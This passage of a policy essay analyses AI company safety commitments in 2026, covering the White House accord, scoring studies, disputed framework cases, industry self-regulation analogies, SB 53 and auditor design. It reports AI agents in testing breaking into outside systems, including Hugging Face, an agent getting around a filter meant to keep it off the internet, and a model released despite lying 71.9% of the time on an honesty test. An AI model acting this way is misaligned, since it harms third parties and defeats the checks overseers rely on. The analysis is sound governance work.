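A broader promise followed on September 29, when President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that each company should set up:

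- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any faults.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. It sets no common testing method or auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company chooses its own. Under the clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a weak control that worked as designed would pass. Those clauses do not require a company to publish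 the auditor's findings, something Illinois will require from 2028.

The accord still goes beyond what most of its signatories had promised before. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia at zero for internal audit, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI at 10% for external audit. OpenAI was the only signatory to score above 25% for a board committee on risk. A company that carried out all four layers would probably have to change how it works.

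The administration has followed up. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the White House's task force had adopted its charter by the middle of the month. On December 3 officials and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives as follows:

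- **By December 31, 2026:** each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces how it will put its controls in place.
- **By January 31, 2027:** minimum standards for the controls are in force, and the board committee meets to review compliance.

The companies said only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting on time. Even so, anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date if the company names the auditor. Almost nothing in the 2023 commitments was as easy to check.

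### What three scoring studies found

Three studies have scored the companies on their promises or their safety practices. Each study measured something different, so the columns below are not comparable.

| | White House commitments met, to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety practice, to June 2026, out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) |
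|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not scored |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not scored |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not scored |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not scored |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | 0.33 |

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety tests. They searched all 16 signatories' own public documents up to December 31, 2024, and gave a company a point for each indicator those documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the items before discussing them. The average score was 53%, and Apple's was the lowest at 13%.

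A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof. The company may have acted without saying so, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The problem is worst for the security of model weights, where eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, because a company with excellent defences has good reason not to describe them. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, since none of the other five companies met more than two of the three indicators.)

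Secrecy is a less convincing excuse for other gaps. *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of red-teaming and of marking AI-generated content, but much less evidence of information sharing or public reporting.

The scores can also make companies look better than they are. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. A high score does not show that a commitment changed what a company did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first seven were already working in ways that fit the commitments.

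Stelling and colleagues measured how much twelve safety frameworks commit companies to do, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores were to be expected, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, but a company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54%. Most companies could therefore promise much more without devising anything new. The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

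These assessments covered only the companies' frameworks, so they could not measure conduct. A company would score well for a strong framework even if it ignored it, and would get no credit for doing more than it had promised. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the customary document reporting them. The method also gives credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch anything.

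For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on the promises and conduct of nine companies. Its 37 indicators covered benchmark results, lawsuits, whistleblowing policies and answers to a survey, which five companies returned, among other evidence. Seven outside experts graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

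This broader view has its own weaknesses. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator, and nobody could check what the companies said about their internal practices. The institute also campaigns for stricter rules on AI, though it left the grading to the panel. But some findings don't depend on the weighting. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, although several have rules that depend on the answer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause.

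The evidence in all three studies predates the costly pauses of late summer, the pledge on embedded evaluators and the accord.

### Four disputed cases

Individual cases show more than averages do about what happens when a promise conflicts with a product. Gallagher describes four. Her group raised the complaints, so the companies' replies deserve attention.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had classed as "High" in cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work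 alone for long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

OpenAI says it has no robust way to test whether a model can work alone for long periods. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company could therefore keep releasing models with this ability without ever learning that the safeguards were required.

**Google** updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems, on February 12, 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation when an update brings a "material increase in performance". Asked whether it had published one, Google said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and the existing evaluations applied. It later said further tests had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the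 update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on that newer model.

If so, Google's first answer was misleading. But Google may still have kept its promise, which was to evaluate the model. Stelling and colleagues note that it had not promised to publish the results. Outsiders have only Google's word that it did the tests.

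xAI set one of the few numerical limits. Its August 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model is, if anything, more dangerous when it acts on a computer than when it chats. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, which could reflect a real improvement or training aimed at the test.

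This is the clearest breach of the four, and it is clear only because xAI had named a figure. A company that had promised to "consider" a model's honesty could have released the same product without breaking that promise. Ranking companies by the number of promises they have broken therefore tends to favor those that make vague promises.

**Anthropic** changed its promise openly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pausing if a model became dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced this with a commitment only to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while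 competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher), because a dangerous finding could force Anthropic into a ruinous pause. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable judgements as a result.

His account is credible because it reflects badly on his own company, and it applies to any rule that attaches a drastic consequence to a test that the company itself grades. One remedy is to remove the consequence, which relieves the pressure on the testers but also means that less happens when they find something. The other is to give the testing to someone who would not lose money from the result.

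Anthropic could drop the pause from its voluntary policy without changing the document that California can enforce, so dropping it had no obvious legal consequences. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls this framework much thinner than the scaling policy and says it sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

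Anthropic kept its word if it had promised only to follow the current version of its policy. But a promise to stop at a dangerous point is worth much less if the company can withdraw it before reaching that point. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still gave Anthropic its highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-, partly because the policy provides for outside reviews.

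### Costly restraint in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both said in the first half of 2026 that they favoured having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute notes how many conditions they attached: well-funded companies in several countries, including China, would all have to stop at once on terms that each could verify. Yet within months both companies had paused some of their work alone. Several decisions in 2026 cost a company money, time or customers:

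- **Early 2026:** Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.
- **August 7:** OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of danger in its framework, for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported.
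- **August 18:** OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. In *Path to Astra* (2026) it added that it had held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until August 28.
- **August 31:** In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. It had also halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside groups.
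- **Late September:** OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.
- **September 28:** *The Wall Street Journal*, relayed by Reuters, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

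These acts are hard to dismiss as publicity, because a company in a close race loses valuable time when it stops training. Some of the delays were short, though. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. Also, most accounts come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can verify a pause no better than they can verify a safety test.

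### Why the companies stopped

A pause based on a prior commitment should start when a model crosses a line in the company's framework and end when the company has put the specified safeguard in place. OpenAI's decision of August 7 comes closest to this pattern. Its 2025 framework requires safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development, so OpenAI had a written reason to restrict work on Astra before release. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms also followed limits the company had already stated.

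The other pauses do not fit that description well. Anthropic suspended its training environments six months after deleting its commitment to pause, so that commitment cannot have caused the suspension. OpenAI made the end of its September pause depend on its own confidence and set no test that an outsider could apply. According to Axios, it also said in August that it would rewrite its safety rules, which suggests that it had not foreseen what went wrong when it wrote the existing ones.

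Incidents explain the timing of these decisions much better. OpenAI's August pauses came within weeks of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's followed its disclosure that its own models had broken into three organisations. According to the Press Trust of India, the September pause came days after an agent in training got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, because internal tests revealed the fault before the model's public release. But those tests looked for the same kind of behaviour that had caused the summer's incidents.

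Fear of the authorities may have contributed. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating AI companies even before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. In June the government had already forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models. New federal legislation was a smaller threat, since Trump was publicly rejecting it. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on September 9, which suggests that avoiding them was not its only aim, though it may have hoped to shape rules it expected anyway. Because an incident also raises the risk of lawsuits and investigations, it is impossible to tell from timing alone whether a company is worried about the danger or about the consequences for itself.

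The frameworks may still have helped indirectly. A company that has promised to test for dangerous behaviour needs staff and methods to do so, and these are also useful when something unexpected happens. But stopping after an incident protects the public only if the danger first appears in an accident small enough to survive.

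## When does self-regulation work, and what does law add?

A developer that pauses or pays for a safeguard on its own may fall behind rivals that do neither. Companies in other industries have faced the same problem and tried to police themselves. American nuclear operators built a respected inspection body, backed by a federal regulator. American chemical companies set up a programme without penalties, and its members cut pollution no faster than other firms did.

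### A safeguard as a two-firm game

Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer, and a rival called Fenwick each run a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The filter costs money and annoys some customers. Each company can keep its filter or drop it. The table shows, in invented numbers, what each outcome is worth to each company, with Larkspur's number first.

| | Fenwick keeps the filter | Fenwick drops it |
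|---|---|---|
| **Larkspur keeps the filter** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **Larkspur drops it** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Fenwick keeps its filter, Larkspur gets 10 by dropping its own and only 8 by keeping it. If Fenwick drops its filter, Larkspur gets 5 by dropping its own and only 3 by keeping it. Dropping the filter is better by 2 either way, and Fenwick is in the same position. Both companies therefore drop their filters and get 5 each, although both would prefer the 8 they would each get if both kept them.

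Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 3 on any company that drops the filter. A company that drops it alone gets 7, which is less than the 8 it would get by keeping it. If both drop it, each gets 2, though either could have gotten 3 by keeping it. Keeping the filter is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither company has to pay the penalty.

Any penalty above 2 works if the regulator catches every breach, but it has to exceed 4 if the regulator catches only half of them. SB 53's maximum penalty looks small by this standard. A one-month delay for an outside test cost Larkspur $40 million in sales, while skipping a promised test would cost it at most $1 million per violation. The EU could fine Larkspur up to $60 million for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. The expected fine would exceed a $40 million gain if the chance of detection was more than two in three.

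### What the game leaves out

Customers can punish a company too. If Larkspur drops the filter and loses 3 in sales because banks and hospitals no longer trust it, the effect is the same as a fine of 3. But those customers have to find out that the filter is gone, and others may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. Lawsuits can also deter a company, though only up to the amount it can pay.

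The companies also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each keeps its filter until the other drops its own, then drops it for good. A company that drops its filter first gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in every later one. It has no reason to do so if it values each round at least 40% as much as the one before.

This arrangement needs no law, but each company must be able to see what the other is doing and must expect the competition to continue. If a company thinks the first developer to automate its own research will stay ahead permanently, it has little reason to care about later rounds. With ten companies instead of two, a single defector can undo the arrangement for everyone.

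The table has no numbers for the public, including the people who would die in an epidemic, so two companies could both keep a weak filter and get 8 each while leaving everyone else in danger. The companies prefer joint restraint here only because I set the numbers that way.

If dropping the filter together were worth 9 to each of them instead of 5, they would have no shared reason to keep it, and only an outsider could make them do so.

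### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies had a shared reason to improve. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the main American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

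The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Companies were told to keep reducing waste, for example, but not by how much. They graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used a compulsory federal register of toxic emissions, which covered 3,606 of the industry's plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and type.

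Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme improved its members' environmental performance, though their results don't establish that it did harm.

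The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years. Non-members' reductions sped up after 1990 while members' did not, perhaps because the programme drew public attention to non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make their emissions look higher. The study did not measure accidents, which are closer to what people fear from AI.

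The industry replied that Responsible Care had changed. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the scheme had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. These changes moved it towards what King and Lenox had said it lacked.

### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the industry had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, to inspect its own plants. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees judged the institute a success. The title refers to the operators' belief that one more accident anywhere could ruin them all.

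The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, described how it worked in about 2010. Every two years, a team of about 20 people, two-thirds of them on loan from the industry, studied each site's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks there. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president read out all the grades to the 26 utilities' chief executives in a private room, and an executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain himself on the spot. The industry's insurer also saw the grades and charged plants with better grades less.

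INPO could not close a plant itself. That power lay with the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees, as quoted by King and Lenox, described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where they found employees asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the Commission to order a shutdown. An industry panel then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several executives lost their jobs.

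Emergency shutdowns and radiation accidents became much less common over the following decades. It is uncertain how much INPO contributed to this, because every American nuclear utility belonged to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and federal officials were inspecting the same plants throughout. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, praised its results in a presentation but called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient."

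Nuclear operators also had unusually strong financial reasons to cooperate. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a safer plant usually earns more. American law also makes each operator pay extra insurance premiums after a major accident at any operator's plant. Reddy notes that this gave every operator a stake in the others' safety.

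Newcomers may not all take part in this arrangement. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, though some of the others may join later. The federal regulator also plans to reduce its own inspections of power plants, which its chairman justifies partly by the industry's strong safety culture. But self-regulation works partly because of federal oversight, so reducing inspections may weaken it.

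### Self-regulation that forestalls a law

Companies sometimes restrain themselves to avoid regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a public that can campaign for a law at a cost. As an invented example, suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign would cost 4. If companies voluntarily deliver 7, the law would add only 3, so the campaign is not worthwhile. The public is still better off with 7 than with the 6 it would have gained from the law after the cost of campaigning.

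Their data on toxic chemicals fit this account. Companies cut their emissions more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, rose. But the public gains only if companies keep up the cuts after campaigners stop pressing for them.

The public may also settle for much less than 7. In the experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Unfortunately, a voluntary scheme also needs full participation to prevent its members from undercutting one another.

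American electric utilities are an example of the danger of accepting a voluntary plan in place of regulation. They opposed rules on the toxic ash left by burning coal, and the Environmental Protection Agency deferred to the industry's own plan. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The plan did not prevent the spill, though a law might not have either.

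The White House accord of September 2026 could have a similar effect on AI legislation. Gallagher reports that in March the White House had recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. But Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a law that year, which they would not have done if they had wanted only to avoid one.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

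King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes have an outside threat to discipline members, impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules. The nuclear case suggests further conditions. AI developers meet only some of these conditions.

| Condition | In other industries | Among AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
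| **Few companies** | 26 nuclear utilities | Mostly met at the frontier, but makers of free models can stay outside |
| **One accident hurts everyone** | Three Mile Island and Bhopal damaged whole industries | Partly met: the summer's escapes brought scrutiny to several companies |
| **Safety saves the company money** | Emergency shutdowns are expensive | Met for reliability, but not for filters against rare misuse |
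| **Weak competition** | Regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities | Not met |
| **Outsiders can measure results** | A federal register recorded toxic emissions | Mostly not met |
| **Someone can punish a breach** | Federal officials could shut a reactor | Met in the EU; weakly met in the United States |

Lawfare reports that every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helps its members coordinate on managing risk. The forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Wang and colleagues found that its six members had the six highest scores for keeping their White House commitments. That is a better record than Responsible Care's members had, but the forum may have attracted companies that were already more careful.

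Simpson, Ortega and Trager are more hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They use examples from aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary industry bodies can make good use of companies' expertise. This is plausible for sharing test methods or warnings about a new kind of attack, since a company loses little by helping its rivals in these ways, but much less plausible for an agreement to delay a profitable model.

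Competition law makes such agreements even harder. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often prevent an industry association from penalising members who break a collective promise. A statute can impose the same duty on every company without requiring them to agree among themselves.

The safety body should also be separate from the industry's lobbyists. The National Commission found that the American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while lobbying against stricter regulation. An industry representative said the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator". From 2004 to 2009, workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both, so American rules or working culture were evidently worse in some way that the companies had not corrected themselves.

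### How SB 53 makes a promise enforceable

California's SB 53 lets the state punish large developers for breaking safety promises they wrote themselves. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, so each definite promise in the framework becomes a legal duty. The law also prohibits the developer from misleading anyone about whether it is complying.

Anthropic supported this design before SB 53 passed. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025) argues that a ban on lying about compliance would give existing whistleblower laws a clear violation to apply to. It also argues that a law would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models become more powerful.

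The second claim is only half right, because a company can no longer withdraw its framework altogether but can still publish a weaker one. In the two-firm game, SB 53 would penalise Larkspur for secretly dropping the filter after promising to keep it, but not for announcing a new framework without the filter.

### One document for the law and another for ambition

Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework that satisfies SB 53 and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy with more detailed commitments that it treats as voluntary. Any other developer could divide its promises the same way.

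Gallagher thinks this defeats the purpose of the law, because only the vague document is binding, not the detailed one. She expects other companies to follow, since Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety. Independent audits would not solve the problem, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had met its compliance framework. On this reading, the law gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible in binding documents.

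The argument for a legal minimum is that it leaves companies room to experiment. Gallagher quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who regards SB 53's lack of detailed requirements as a possible strength because the technology is changing too fast for officials to set the best standards. Anthropic similarly argued that evaluation methods become outdated within months. If every sentence of a company's most ambitious policy could bring a lawsuit, its lawyers would remove the untested ideas first. If the legally binding document is separate from that policy, the company can try an idea in public and drop it if it fails.

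But SB 53 already allows some of this. A developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes a justification, as Larkspur did when it cut back its outside testing. Anthropic could therefore have put its fuller policy under the law and revised it as it learned. It would have lost the freedom to break a promise before changing it, and risked disputes over ambiguous promises. OpenAI's argument about the wording of its own framework shows that this risk is real, but it is a reason to write clearly as well as to promise less.

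The critics' causal claim is also unproven. Anthropic weakened its voluntary policy in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, but its staff explained the change by citing competitors and the pressure on its testers, not the law. Gallagher identifies no promise that Anthropic dropped because of SB 53. The evidence so far supports the more modest criticism that the law failed to protect the stronger promises a company had already made.

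Legislators could narrow the gap between the two documents by specifying more of what the legal one must contain. For example, they could require each framework to name at least one test result that would stop a release. Companies would still choose the test, but they could no longer satisfy the law by listing risk levels without attaching consequences to them.

### Private checkers under public supervision

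In US financial reporting, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit body, writes the accounting rules. A separate auditor checks each public company's accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees the system. Gallagher recommends a similar division of work for AI, since a public company cannot write the accounting rules for its own audit.

Unlike accountants, who broadly agree on what counts as revenue and can trace a figure back to bank records, AI evaluators don't yet agree on how to measure a model's danger. An AI standards board would therefore have to do much of the research before it could write the rules.

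Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose **regulatory markets** as a way to get that research done. The government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps a beginner make a biological weapon. It would license private regulators to develop ways to achieve that outcome. One might rely on tests before release and another on monitoring customers' use. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the government could revoke the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the outcome.

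Competition should reward private regulators that find cheaper or better methods. It could also reward lenient ones, because developers choose whom to hire. The government can guard against this by checking outcomes, which is easy for something like exhaust fumes but very hard for a catastrophe that has never happened.

California adopted a voluntary version in 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models and systems. The state's Government Operations Agency will direct the framework, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade news site CIO Dive.

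SB 813 became simpler as it moved through the legislature. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards. The lower set would have covered compliance with California law, and the higher set would have been used to recognise systems that went well beyond it.

Neither law makes a frontier developer hire an auditor, so neither directly changes the choice in the two-firm game. They could still matter if customers or insurers start asking for verification. A supply of registered auditors would also help Illinois, which requires yearly audits from 2028.

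Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a single industry body. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that in July 2026 he proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision and is funded by them.

| | Who writes the detailed rules | Who checks | Can a developer opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
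| **SB 53** | Each developer | The developer | No |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | Each developer | An auditor the developer hires | No |
| **SB 813 and AB 1405** | The state sets requirements for the checkers | A verification organisation or registered auditor | Yes |
| **Regulatory market** | Competing licensed regulators | The regulator the developer hires | No |
| **Body modelled on FINRA** | The industry body, with government approval | The industry body | No |

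With a single regulatory body, developers could not choose a more lenient one. But the largest companies would probably supply most of its money and expertise, and might steer it towards rules that suited them.

### Evaluator shopping

Developers who choose their own evaluators have a reason to pick the least demanding one. Suppose five organisations can test Larkspur's models and one of them rarely finds a problem. Larkspur and its rivals may all hire that one. The other four then have to become more lenient or lose customers, even if nobody asks for a dishonest report.

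In proposals from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests several remedies. A government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. In the example, the lenient organisation would get about a fifth of the work instead of all of it, and would gain nothing by being lenient.

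Money from the government or a shared industry fund would keep evaluators from depending on any one developer. The government could also license evaluators, make them disclose financial ties, and require a waiting period before their staff take jobs at companies they have assessed. Anthropic would let evaluators publish their criticisms as long as they protected confidential information.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports part of this package. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) instead had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

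The spot checks worked because a second person could measure the same chimney. An evaluator's judgement that a model is unlikely to help cause an epidemic is much harder to check. Random assignment also requires a pool of good evaluators, and Anthropic accepts that a mature one does not yet exist. It suggests a government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself.

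## When should a narrow rule be tightened, and by whom?

Supporters of narrow rules want governments to begin with a light rule and tighten it when evidence of danger appears. Some appeared in 2026. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had called for binding federal rules, and the White House had arranged voluntary reviews of new models. Congress had passed no such rules, and lawmakers were still arguing about whether the federal government or the states should tighten regulation.

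### What counted as new evidence

In April Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Software makers can use such a model to find and repair flaws, and attackers can use it to break in. Anthropic was describing its own product, and calling a model dangerously capable also advertises it. But Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that Trump administration officials had dismissed such worries for months, then changed their tone after the announcement.

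Then, in the summer, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations' systems. None of the known incidents came close to meeting SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. Mythos had shown what a model could do if people misused it, but these models attacked outsiders without anyone asking them to. OpenAI had not released the model behind the Hugging Face breach, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent it.

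Amodei had expected transparency laws to provide the warning. SB 53 probably contributed little to this one because it defines a reportable incident narrowly. The public learned of the breaches because companies disclosed them.

### How positions moved

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why he had first asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024 he thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but he did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law could have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. After Mythos he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those the Federal Aviation Administration applies to aircraft. Under those rules, outsiders would test the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse a release.

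He would still hold back the harshest measures. AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, he writes, and might then need stricter rules, but he does not want to impose them before the danger arises. This fits his January principle that the burden should match the evidence. But a regulator cannot use a comparison with nuclear material as a test, so the next tightening would again depend on people agreeing that the danger had changed.

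OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on September 9, less than two months after it disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The request was only partly a concession, because national rules would also suit a company that would rather not follow different rules in fifty states.

At the federal level, President Trump signed an order at the start of June setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, was already working voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Developers can decline a voluntary review, but the same administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced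 models that month, so the government could intervene without a frontier law.

Opposition to strict rules continued. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in September Trump was still rejecting new restrictions. Matt Schruers of CCIA, the technology trade group, warned in March that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenges. By December he agreed with his fellow panelists that AI needed more oversight, but Keith reports that he wanted lawmakers to define what an audit would measure before requiring one. That is a fair demand as long as evaluators lack an agreed measure of danger.

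Legislators who react quickly to an incident can also write a bill that fails to cover it. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. But the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model, so the bill may not cover it.

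### Anthropic's June framework

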